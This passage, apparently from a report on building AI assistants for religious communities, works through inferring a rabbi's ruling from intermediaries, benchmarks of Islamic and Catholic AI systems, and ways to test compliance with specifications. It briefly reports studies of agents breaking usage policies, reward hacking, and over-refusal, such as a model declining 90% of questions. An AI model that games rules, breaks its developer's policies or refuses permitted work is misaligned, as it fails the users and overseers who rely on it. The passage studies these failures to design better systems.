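The last row might describe an employee who writes that she can't cope any more. The conversation is just as open-ended and the rabbi's sentence is just as unclear, but refusing could do far more harm. A single default for all unlisted conversation would be wrong for one of these cases.

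How bad a mistake is also depends on the community's values. Ten minutes of idle chat may seem harmless to an engineer but may be what the rabbi was trying to prevent. If the firm can get only a rough idea of his priorities, it should at least find out whether he would prefer the assistant to err towards refusing.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. In an earlier example, the people handling the rabbi's sentence thought a topic ban was three and a half times as likely as a conversation ban. If we started from those odds, the probability of a conversation ban after accounting for the list would be 0.10, barely above the threshold.

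*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible reward functions. The firm could do something similar by choosing a design that both readings allow, such as a form that drafts payment reminders and has no chat box. This protects the firm only against the readings it has thought of. If the rabbi meant a licensing rule, the form could still serve people he wanted to exclude.

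### When a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks a question only if the answer would improve its next action enough to be worth the trouble. It estimates the improvement using a weighted list of things the user might want. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned more.

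The same calculation works for the bookkeeper's chat. A reliable answer from the rabbi would remove the whole expected loss of 0.73. If the committee relays his answer correctly 90% of the time, the expected loss falls only to 0.35, so the relayed answer is worth 0.38, about half as much. But one answer would settle every later chat of this kind, so the firm can justify a slow and awkward exchange of letters if the product has many users.

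A relayed answer can become worthless when the stakes are higher. After the committee relays "permitted", there is still a 4% chance that the rabbi forbids the chat. If wrongly allowing it carries a loss of 30, that chance is enough to give refusing the lower expected loss. The assistant would then refuse whatever the committee reported, so the firm would need an answer written by the rabbi himself.

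Most recent methods assume that the person in the conversation is the one whose wishes count. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told what it is, and needs a model of how people respond to its actions. An office assistant that learned from the bookkeeper in this way would learn what she wants, which may be exactly what the rabbi forbade. She can tell the assistant whether a message is for work, but she can't tell it what the rabbi meant.

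The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also skips questions when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. But an authority who doesn't talk to the builders may never see the mistake.

### Three lists from one committee

Suppose the committee sends three lists over a year, each containing only topics. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several reward functions by assuming that the designer wrote each one independently, guided only by the true reward and the environment at hand. If the firm assumed this about the lists, the probability of a conversation ban would fall to 0.05, below the threshold of 0.09, and the assistant would start chatting.

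But the committee wrote all three lists from the same understanding of the rabbi. Suppose it correctly recognises a topic ban seven times in eight and a conversation ban three times in four. It sends a list nine times in ten if it believes he meant a topic ban, and one time in ten otherwise. The probability of a single list is then 0.8 if he meant a topic ban and 0.3 if he meant a conversation ban, as before. After three lists, the probability of a conversation ban is still 0.22, and a hundred more would leave it there, because they would only make the firm surer of what the committee believes.

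### Assistants built on published rulings

Developers can draw on an authority's published words without going through the committee. They usually rely on *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from.

Kikar HaShabbat, a Haredi news site, described such a system in August 2026. Asaf Lecht built it on the books, writings and lessons of his rabbi, Yehoshua Inbal. Lecht had found that general models answered most of his questions about Jewish law correctly but were wrong on many others. His system flags subjects that its sources don't cover. The site promises "absolute" accuracy but reports no measurements. Inbal welcomed the project, which makes it easier than building for an authority who avoids contact with the builders.

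Catholic developers can draw on a large official library. Matthew Harvey Sanders, founder of the Catholic AI company Longbeard, considers the technology "absolutely worth the risk" (Clarke, 2026, *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*). *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) reports his hope that AI could be among history's greatest vehicles for spreading the faith, but neither statement is evidence of accuracy.

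Even an official text doesn't settle how to advise someone. *FaithfulBench* (2026) tests AI counsel on 76 Catholic scenarios, each tied to a paragraph of the Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching. It treats the Catechism as "a norm, not a director", and takes its guidance on pastoral tone from other works, including Ignatius of Loyola's *Spiritual Exercises*. An AI given only the Catechism might state the doctrine correctly and still answer a grieving person badly.

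*Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. It searches the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports about the Prophet), Qur'an commentary and an encyclopedia of Islamic law. Its system instructions tell it to answer in the Sunni tradition and not to declare any one legitimate position definitively correct. Kadous and colleagues call these instructions a theological document as much as a technical one, and publish them so that others can inspect the policy.

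Outside researchers designed the two main tests in the table. IslamicMMLU is multiple-choice. The other, *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), draws 718 questions from 38 legal texts and seven schools of law. The last column shows how often answers to those questions contained invented or unsupported material.

| System | Multiple choice, correct | Legal questions, correct | Legal questions, invented material |
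|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 94.2% | 64.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.9% | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 65.6% | 19.2% |

Despite its library, Ansari was no more accurate on the legal questions than the two general models in the table, which newer models have since replaced. It did worst, at 43.6%, on tasks such as listing the exact conditions for a valid contract, the kind of detail a builder needs to turn rulings into rules. But it challenged false assumptions in a question 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5.

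Retrieval helps weaker models. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) gave a small model access to the Qur'an, and its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 38.9%. It reached 48.9% when the model could search repeatedly and read verses before answering, and their best system scored 57.3%. The test included only questions with a single answer, so these scores don't show how the systems handle disputes between schools.

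Some developers also separate questions by type. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant that sends each question to one of nine specialised handlers, including calculators for inheritance and zakat (obligatory alms). This makes sense because a program can calculate a fixed share exactly, but a family quarrel over the same inheritance may need a scholar.

Knowing when not to answer is a separate skill. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models for it, using questions sorted by the four main Sunni schools. Elmahjub and colleagues report that GPT-4o, the most accurate model in that test, answered 46% correctly in English and 28% in Arabic. Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got 1% wrong. A system this cautious is of little use alone, but it could work if someone is available to answer the questions it declines. A Saudi fatwa robot, for example, answers only from already verified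 fatwas and connects users to a live scholar for anything else.

Amar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* that Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads a yeshiva in Israel, uses AI almost daily "because it gets half the things right", though it has cited responsa that don't exist. He lets it help find sources, as long as someone checks the books. He won't let it choose between authorities' opinions, and on new problems he treats its answer only as a starting point.

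### What the published record leaves out

A system can quote a ruling accurately and still apply it to the wrong person. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Ibn al-Qayyim's view that the same legal principle can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances. A search could return the mufti's emergency permission for alcohol to someone who is not in an emergency. To prevent this, the builder should store the question and the circumstances with each ruling, although many collections record these only briefly.

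Authorities also keep some permissions private. The Talmud has a phrase for a ruling that is correct but not taught in public. A rabbi might let one exhausted mother use a device he forbids to everyone else, and ask her not to mention it. Suppose he grants half of 100 such requests, but publishes 80% of his refusals and 20% of his permissions. The published record will contain 40 refusals and 10 permissions. A model trained on it would estimate that he grants 20% of requests instead of 50%, and a longer record would make it more confident in the wrong figure.

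The builder can correct for this if it knows roughly how often each kind of ruling gets published, but an outsider rarely does. This also doesn't mean that the assistant should grant the private permissions. The rabbi may have been lenient because he knew the woman, and he may have kept quiet because he didn't want a general rule. An assistant that offered everyone the same permission would make his private ruling public, so it would be better to send such cases back to a rabbi.

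### Which Hinduism?

Many traditions include several valid views, so a builder can't recover a single answer from the texts. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus about how AI systems handle their religion for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*. One participant said that the answers usually resembled popular devotional stories about gods in human form and seldom reflected Advaita, a philosophical tradition in which the self and ultimate reality are one. He didn't consider the devotional answers wrong, but he objected that the systems presented one part of Hinduism as the whole.

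The systems missed local knowledge in a similar way. When a woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, it answered about the god Rama. Another participant asked about caste and got a "textbook answer" about people's qualities and duties, which didn't match caste as people experience it in Bangladesh. Some participants noticed that the systems would accept that caste depends on birth when prompted differently, which a builder who tested only the first kind of prompt would have missed.

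Participants also valued the access AI gave them. One man said that caste norms barred him from touching certain scriptures because he wasn't a Brahmin, and that he used AI "like a loophole" to learn what they contained. Those who uphold the restriction would call this a failure of alignment, but he plainly would not. They disagree about whose judgement counts, which more accurate retrieval can't resolve.

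Das and colleagues recommend *interpretive alignment*, in which a system discloses its limits, identifies the tradition an answer comes from, offers several readings where believers disagree and avoids speaking with sacred authority. They don't claim that 15 people, recruited partly through their own networks, represent Hindus in general, and didn't measure how often the errors occur. But their examples show that an answer can look recognisably Hindu and still be wrong for the person who asked.

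Their advice suits a general assistant for a religion with no central authority. It would be a mistake in the office-assistant case, where the community has chosen its rabbi and expects to follow him. Rabbi Chuta, for example, objects to AI that offers people a choice of opinions. Before deciding how many views to show, a builder needs to know whether the community thinks the choice between them is up to the user.

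Instructions to be neutral don't remove the problem either. Ansari's answers on the multiple-choice test leaned towards the Shafi'i school of law, although it is instructed to present different positions fairly. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that training on fatwas from a single source could create a "legal monoculture". But a single source may be right for a community that follows one authority, as long as the source is that authority.

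### Can a model stand in for the rabbi?

A builder could go further and ask a language model to answer as the rabbi would. Retrieval at least returns something he said, whereas the model would produce new verdicts in his voice, and a reader may not be able to tell which ones rest on a real ruling.

Research on simulated people gives mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model imitate them. The imitations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Toubia and colleagues had less success in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their simulated counterparts averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the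 real ones. Both teams had far more private information about their subjects than a builder will have about a rabbi who avoids outsiders, and neither asked for rulings on religious law.

When a model knows little about an individual, it may rely on a general picture of the group. *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models' imitations of 16 demographic identities with answers from 3,200 people. The models often sounded more like outsiders describing a group than like its members, and they understated the differences within it. Those models are now old, but the same problem could mislead a builder. A model imitating a stereotypical "strict Hasidic rabbi" would probably ban AI outright and miss the permission for filtered technical tools in the Ger letter.

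The builder's wording can also change the imitation. Kadous and colleagues report that a one-page instruction to be steadfast raised Ansari's score for holding an appropriate position under pressure, from 0.48 to 0.84. That was an improvement, but it also means a company could make its simulated rabbi firmer or more lenient by editing a page, perhaps without noticing that it had replaced the real rabbi's judgement with its own.

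Many authorities would reject such a system however accurate it became. Elmahjub and colleagues report that the council of Nahdlatul Ulama in Indonesia prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. Harel says he is afraid of giving a wrong answer when someone brings him a question, and that a machine could never have this reverent fear even if it stopped inventing sources. Several of the Hindus Das and colleagues interviewed accepted AI pictures of a deity but objected to videos in which the deity speaks. One participant used to laugh at false quotations from Krishna online, but felt uncomfortable laughing once Krishna himself appeared to say them.

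A simulated rabbi can still help the firm prepare its next letter. The firm could ask it about a few hundred invented conversations and look for cases where small changes in the prompt reverse the verdict. If the verdict on a payment reminder written in a warm tone keeps changing, the firm should ask the real rabbi about that reminder.

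## Checking intermediaries against each other

A builder with only one intermediary has nothing to compare that intermediary's account with. If it has three, and they make mistakes independently, it can estimate how accurate each one is without seeing any of the authority's answers.

### Three accuracies from three agreement rates

In the office-assistant case, suppose the committee's secretary, a school principal and a shopkeepers' representative have all heard the rabbi speak about the assistant. The firm gives each of them the same list of test cases and asks them separately how he would rule. The secretary is right with probability p₁ and the principal with probability p₂, whether the true answer is yes or no. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

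a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

One agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. If the secretary and the principal agree on 80% of cases, each could be right 89% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 80% of the time. Adding the representative brings in one more unknown but two more equations:

| Pair | Agreement rate (a) | 2a − 1 |
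|---|---|---|
| Secretary and principal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Secretary and representative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Principal and representative | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The firm can find the secretary's accuracy by multiplying the two figures that involve him and dividing by the one that does not. The result, 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.80, is the square of 2p₁ − 1, so p₁ is about 0.95. The same method gives about 0.84 for the principal and 0.77 for the representative. The equations would fit equally well if all three were wrong at these rates instead of right, so the firm must assume that each is right more than half the time.

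Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 cases and about 0.09 with 30. The rabbi would never answer 100 questions, but his intermediaries might.

The firm can use each intermediary's accuracy to settle disagreements. Suppose the rabbi permits and forbids equally often. If the secretary and the principal agree against the representative, they are right 96% of the time. If the secretary disagrees with both of the others, he is right 52% of the time, so the firm has learned almost nothing. A majority vote would be right on 94.5% of all cases, no better than the secretary alone. But the secretary disagrees with both of the others on only about 7 cases in 100. If the rabbi ruled on those seven, the firm would have the right verdict on 98% of the list.

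Anthropologists use the same equation to estimate how well people know their own culture. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, tested it by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions with known answers. The accuracies they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. Weighting the students' answers by estimated accuracy gave the right answer to every question but one. With only four students, two of whom scored poorly, the method still gave 37 right answers.

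### When someone errs mostly towards "no"

The simple formula does not detect a bias towards prohibition. Suppose three people each forbid 40% of what the rabbi allows but never allow what he forbids. If the rabbi allows half the cases, each person is right 80% of the time, but the formula estimates their accuracy at 86%.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method for patient records, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method estimates a separate error rate for each person and each possible true answer. It starts by guessing the right answers, for instance by majority vote, and calculates everyone's error rates as if the guesses were correct. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

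Three people are again enough. Together they can answer a yes-or-no case in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each person and the share of cases where the true answer is "yes". *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative annotators suffice. However, estimating how often all three give a particular combination of answers takes many more cases than estimating how often two agree. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) tries to avoid this problem by using only pairs.

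The method is less suitable if the authority judges things by degree. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from language models acting as judges, shows that when the true quality lies on a continuous scale, sorting it into classes leaves an error that adding more cases cannot remove. A firm should therefore ask about concrete cases rather than how strict the assistant should be.

### When intermediaries share a teacher

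All these calculations assume that, given the true answer, people's mistakes are independent of one another. In a closed community they often aren't, because members studied under the same teacher, read the same newspaper or discussed the question the evening before.

Suppose three intermediaries are each right 80% of the time. In some cases they all repeat what one teacher told them, and he is also right 80% of the time. In the rest they judge independently.

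| Cases answered from the shared teacher | Agreement between any two | Accuracy the formula gives | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A quarter | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Three quarters | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The problem can be worse if only two of them rely on the teacher. If the secretary and the principal rely on him for half the cases and the representative never does, the formula estimates accuracy at 91% for the first two and 72% for the representative, although all three are equally accurate. A firm that dropped the representative for having the lowest estimate would lose its only independent intermediary.

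The students' single wrong answer was a shared mistake of this kind. Most of them said the star of the film *Spartacus* was Burton, but it was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues concede that nobody can guard against such errors completely.

Their method is better at detecting when people have no common answer. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and their pattern of agreement fitted a single set of beliefs. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, their answers did not fit a single set, and the researchers concluded that these informants had no shared beliefs on the subject. A firm might see a similar pattern if its intermediaries followed different rabbis.

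Testing for this takes at least four intermediaries, because with only three, some set of accuracies will nearly always fit the three agreement rates. Four people form six pairs, each with its own agreement rate, a. If their errors are independent, multiplying 2a − 1 for the secretary and the principal by 2a − 1 for the other two people should give about the same result as pairing the four any other way and multiplying again. The results would differ if two of the four shared a teacher, but not if all four shared one equally.

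The firm should therefore ask each intermediary how they know the answer, and choose people with different teachers. For example, agreement between the two rival kosher phone committees would be better evidence than agreement between two members of the same committee.

### Paying for honest answers

Besides making independent errors, intermediaries may not bother to think or may prefer to give a comfortable answer. Economists have designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answer.

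Paying people whenever they agree doesn't work. In an example from a 2004 working paper on product reviews, a reviewer who had a bad experience still gives the next reviewer a 54% chance of a good one, because good experiences are common. If she is paid for matching the next review, she does best to say that hers was good. Likewise, an intermediary who heard the rabbi forbid something that everybody assumes he allows would do best to keep quiet.

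Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction* instead. The organiser turns each person's report into a forecast of what another person will report, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, reporting "bad" produces a 54% forecast that the next review will be good, and reporting "good" produces a 71% forecast. The reviewer believes the chance is 54%, so the honest report earns more on average. If the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

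She has this incentive only if the other reviewer is honest too. If both report "good" whatever happened, each scores −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when both are honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version repeatedly. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment made collusion easy and honesty effortless, so it probably overstates the advantage of a flat fee. But members of a small committee can coordinate even more easily than strangers online.

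Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works without the organiser knowing the probabilities in advance. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, and people score higher for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents say that the rabbi forbids recipe chats, and the group had predicted 20%. Their answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "he allows them" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so an honest answer is likely to be more common than the group predicted.

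In most tests of the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the serum worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, for instance, people who heard the announcement claimed to recognise fewer invented names, even when each claim earned them a little money. Such a result is evidence that the announcement works, but it provides little evidence about the payment rule.

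More recent results are discouraging. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) assigned 877 people to an ordinary payment, the truth serum, or the truth serum with part of the bonus paid halfway through to build trust. Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to make people admit to more socially undesirable attitudes, but people in both truth serum groups admitted to fewer. The early payment made no significant difference. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) found weak evidence that just predicting other people's answers changes one's own.

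Some newer schemes would suit a small group better. In one by Schoenebeck and Yu, described by Lehmann, three people answer a question. One of them also predicts a second person's answer, then revises the prediction after seeing the third person's answer. The predictor and the third person both earn more if the revised prediction is accurate, and participants earn the most when everyone is honest. In *peer betting*, people bet on how others will answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments to participants, who did more work to find the right answer than people paid a flat fee, but less than people betting on the truth itself. After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them.

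These schemes also assume that respondents care only about the payment, but a committee may care a great deal about what the firm builds. Miller and colleagues point out that a large enough payment can outweigh an outside interest, but the firm would have to know how much the committee values a stricter assistant. They also found no payment that gets the full truth from a "yes man", who knows both the facts and what his boss thinks of them. A junior committee member is in that position if he knows how the chairman will describe the ruling.

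Merely offering an intermediary a bonus for honesty could end the conversation. The Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, voids the testimony of a witness who takes payment for it. Passing on a ruling is not quite the same as testifying in court, but a pious intermediary might well be insulted by the offer. A flat fee for time spent is safer.

### Advisers who want different things

Choosing intermediaries with different interests may work better than paying them. In the earlier model, a committee that wanted the assistant 0.05 stricter than the ruling had only three useful words to choose from. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds a second adviser. Both advisers know the truth, and they speak in turn.

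Krishna and Morgan show that a decision-maker gains nothing by hearing both advisers if they lean the same way. If both want a strict assistant, for example, neither has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. Hearing both helps when they lean in opposite directions, because each can expose the other's exaggeration. One round of advice still doesn't reveal everything, but letting the first adviser reply can, as long as the advisers' interests aren't too extreme.

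Asking the advisers separately can help even when they lean the same way. Suppose the committee wants the assistant 0.05 stricter than the ruling and the principal wants it 0.10 stricter. The firm promises to use whichever report is more lenient. If the ruling is 0.40 and the principal reports it truthfully, the committee gains nothing by saying 0.45, because the firm will still use 0.40. Saying less than 0.40 would move the assistant even further from what the committee wants. The same reasoning applies to the principal, so honest reports are an equilibrium. But if they talk beforehand, they can both say 0.45 and be better off.

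Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that advisers can be led to tell the truth even when interests conflict sharply, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the committee wants less conversation than the rabbi ordered but has no stake in who gets a licence, while the shopkeepers' representative wants more licences but doesn't care about conversation. The firm can ask the committee about licences and the representative about conversation, and neither has a reason to lie. The result also covers cases where interests don't separate so neatly, because the decision-maker can give each adviser influence only in directions where their interests match its own. It fails if both advisers are biased in the same direction, for example if both want everything stricter in the same proportions.

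These models assume the advisers know the ruling exactly and the firm knows what the advisers want. If honest people can also misunderstand the rabbi, a disagreement no longer proves anybody lied. Agreement also proves little if the advisers share an aim. If both kosher phone committees wanted to block the abuse hotlines, a phone company would have learned nothing from comparing their lists.

### Translating back and restating

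When a ruling has to be translated, the firm can check the translation with *back-translation*. One person translates the ruling from Yiddish into English, another translates the English back into Yiddish without seeing the original, and someone who reads Yiddish compares the result with the original.

Back-translation catches gross errors, but a skilled translator may correct a bad sentence when translating it back, without telling anyone. An ambiguous word can also go unnoticed. If "conversation" returns as the same Yiddish word the rabbi used, the firm still doesn't know whether he meant a subject, an activity or a chat window. In 2015 Epstein, Osborne and colleagues tested the method on an English health questionnaire translated for French speakers, and reported that an "expert committee, not back-translation, added value". A firm that can use only one of the two methods should ask several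 bilingual people to discuss the translation together.

An easier check is to have the listener restate the message. Hospital laboratories often ask the person who takes an urgent result by telephone to read it back. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) found 29 errors in 822 such calls, about 3.5%, and the callers corrected them during the call. But a test result is usually a name and a number, and someone could repeat a message like "for earning a living, not for conversation" word for word and still misunderstand it.

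A better check is to have the intermediary explain the rule in new words and then apply it. Doctors call this kind of explanation *teach-back*. In *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues recorded 38 doctors talking to 74 diabetic patients. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of the new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check were much more likely to have better-controlled blood sugar, although doctors who check may also be better doctors in other ways.

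In the office-assistant case, the firm could ask the secretary whether a licensed bookkeeper may chat about her week, and whether an unlicensed apprentice may have an email translated. If he repeats the rule correctly but hesitates over the apprentice, he has probably never asked the rabbi about licences. The firm should record that he didn't know rather than press him for a guess.

### Questions the builder can already answer

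If the firm has some of the rabbi's written rulings, it can mix those cases into the list and check whether the intermediaries report them correctly. Unlike agreement rates, this can reveal a shared mistake. Two people who are each right 90% of the time should both be wrong on about one case in 100 if their errors are independent. If they are wrong on the same four of 50 known cases, they probably share a source.

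Known answers also give people a better reason to be careful than peer prediction does. Lehmann notes that when the truth is available, paying for accuracy makes honesty the best strategy whatever anyone else says, and that even a chance of being checked is enough. An intermediary who cares about his reputation should respond much the same way without payment, as long as he can't tell which cases the firm will check.

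Risk analysis offers evidence that such tests help. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies in which experts estimated unknown quantities after answering questions with known answers. Giving more weight to experts who did well on the known questions beat weighting everyone equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combined accuracy with precision. The advantage came from precision, since equal weighting still reflected the uncertainty in the estimates better. These experts were estimating numbers, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on people who report religious rulings.

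The firm needs more known cases than it might expect, because an intermediary who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99%. It should use equal numbers of refusals and permissions. If 40 of the 50 published rulings are refusals, as in the earlier example, somebody who always says "no" will score 80%. The firm should also avoid famous rulings that everyone knows by heart.

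Secret tests could damage the relationship if an intermediary discovers them. The firm can avoid this by telling intermediaries at the start that it already has the rabbi's answers to some of the cases, without saying which.

### A signature on the finished text

The firm can also send its finished rules back through the committee for the rabbi to sign. The firm then doesn't need to work out who misunderstood whom, because he judges the rules themselves. The FDA does something similar when it corrects a company's minutes of a meeting with the agency.

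A signature means little if the signer hasn't read the text. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms of service required them to hand over their first-born child. Nearly all agreed, and 98% missed the clause. A rabbi will take more care over something that bears his name, but he can hardly review 40 pages of system instructions in a foreign language.

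The community's authority could review one page, in his own language, that states the rule and lists a dozen cases with the verdict the assistant will give in each. The firm should put the cases on which its intermediaries disagreed at the top and leave space beside each case for a correction. A crossed-out verdict would be better evidence that he read the page than a signature alone.

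## Testing and supervising the system once it is built

Suppose the rabbi has corrected the one-page summary and the firm has built its office assistant from it. The assistant may still fail to follow the specification, or the specification may differ from what the rabbi would rule. These faults need different fixes, so the firm has to test for each separately.

### Three verdicts for each test case

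For every test case, the firm should write down the rabbi's ruling, what the specification requires and what the assistant does. In this table, the rabbi meant to ban open-ended conversation, but the firm's specification bans a list of topics.

| A licensed bookkeeper wants to | Rabbi | Specification | Assistant | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment reminder | Yes | Yes | Allows it | Nothing |
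| Argue about the election, a listed topic | No | No | Allows it | The assistant |
| Chat about her week | No | Yes | Allows it | The specification |
| Chat about recipes | No | Yes | Refuses | Both |

In the last row, two faults cancel out, so the case would pass if the firm compared the assistant only with the rabbi. But the refusal is accidental, and the next model update could undo it.

Models follow written rules better than they used to, but not reliably. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 simple, everyday requests covering 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so its top score deserves some caution.

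Results are worse when a task gives the model an incentive to break a rule. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that average legal compliance rose only from 31% to 44%, and that the best model reached 70%. Every model also did things its developer's usage policy forbids, at rates from 2% to 79%.

### Rulings held back from training

To measure how good the specification is, the firm needs rulings that nobody used to write it or to train the assistant, so it should set some aside before work starts. Rulings that come from the same letter or rest on the same reason should all go into the test or all stay out of it. Otherwise, the test will contain near-copies of cases the engineers have already seen.

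If the assistant searches past rulings before it answers, its search must exclude the rulings held back for testing. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) did this for six Reddit communities by drawing precedents only from the training data. Adding precedents raised one system's score from 56.1% to 67.5% on 637 unseen pairs of comments, and by a similar amount on a second unseen set.

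Published rulings are also weak tests because the developer may have trained the underlying model on them. Private letters and recent rulings are better. Each case is a fair test of the specification only once. After the firm has seen a mismatch and rewritten the rule, that case should be treated as training material.

When a ruling has conditions, tests need to check that the system states them as well as the yes or no. *SAHM* (2026), an Arabic benchmark on Islamic finance, scores answers out of 10 against reference fatwas. It gives up to four points for the core ruling and its main justification, and two for conditions and exceptions. If the rabbi permits translation only for licensed staff, an assistant that answers "permitted" has left out the condition that protects the rule.

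Firms often use another model to judge the system's answers, and that model needs checking too. Bhatia and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with human annotators on 79% of 200 religious answers. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, built a test that can be applied to any rulebook. They extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, kept those that an AI system could obey or break in a single response, and wrote four test prompts for each. When they changed the AI judge, one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A firm can therefore use an AI judge to compare two versions of its assistant, but shouldn't tell the committee that the assistant is "92% compliant" based on one judge's scores.

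The extraction step tended to keep a rule and drop its qualifications, so the test sometimes counted permitted behaviour as a violation. The scores also left out questions that a model declined to engage with, so an assistant that often refuses can seem to follow the rules better than it does. The firm should report refusals separately.

### How many cases are enough

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

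| Cases with no failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 test cases if none fail and 473 if one does. The firm should choose the number of cases before it starts, because testing until the results look good makes the confidence figure meaningless.

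No rabbi will rule on 300 cases for a software firm, but the firm needs his rulings only to check whether the specification matches his wishes. Its own staff can work out what the specification requires, so they can test the assistant against it thousands of times. If 20 rulings from the rabbi all match the specification and the assistant passes all 300 tests against it, the upper limits on the two error rates are about 14% and 1%. The assistant could then still depart from the rabbi's wishes in up to about 15% of cases. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the shortage of rulings, so more automated testing would barely reduce it.

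The test cases must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing a system on 300 rewordings of ten questions reveals little about how it will answer other questions. A failure rate that sounds low can still be unacceptable, because at 1,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate means ten failures.

### Rare and serious cases

Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone in danger. A random sample of 300 messages has only a 3% chance of including one, so a perfect result on that sample is almost no evidence of how the assistant treats such people. The firm needs a separate test set of messages from people in danger, with its own pass mark.

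The test set should include cases where the system might wrongly refuse, such as a distressed employee asking for a crisis number, and cases where it might wrongly comply, such as persuasive personal messages like those that got past the Haredi filter in the Shomrim test. Authorities and builders may disagree about which cases are serious, so the committee should help choose them.

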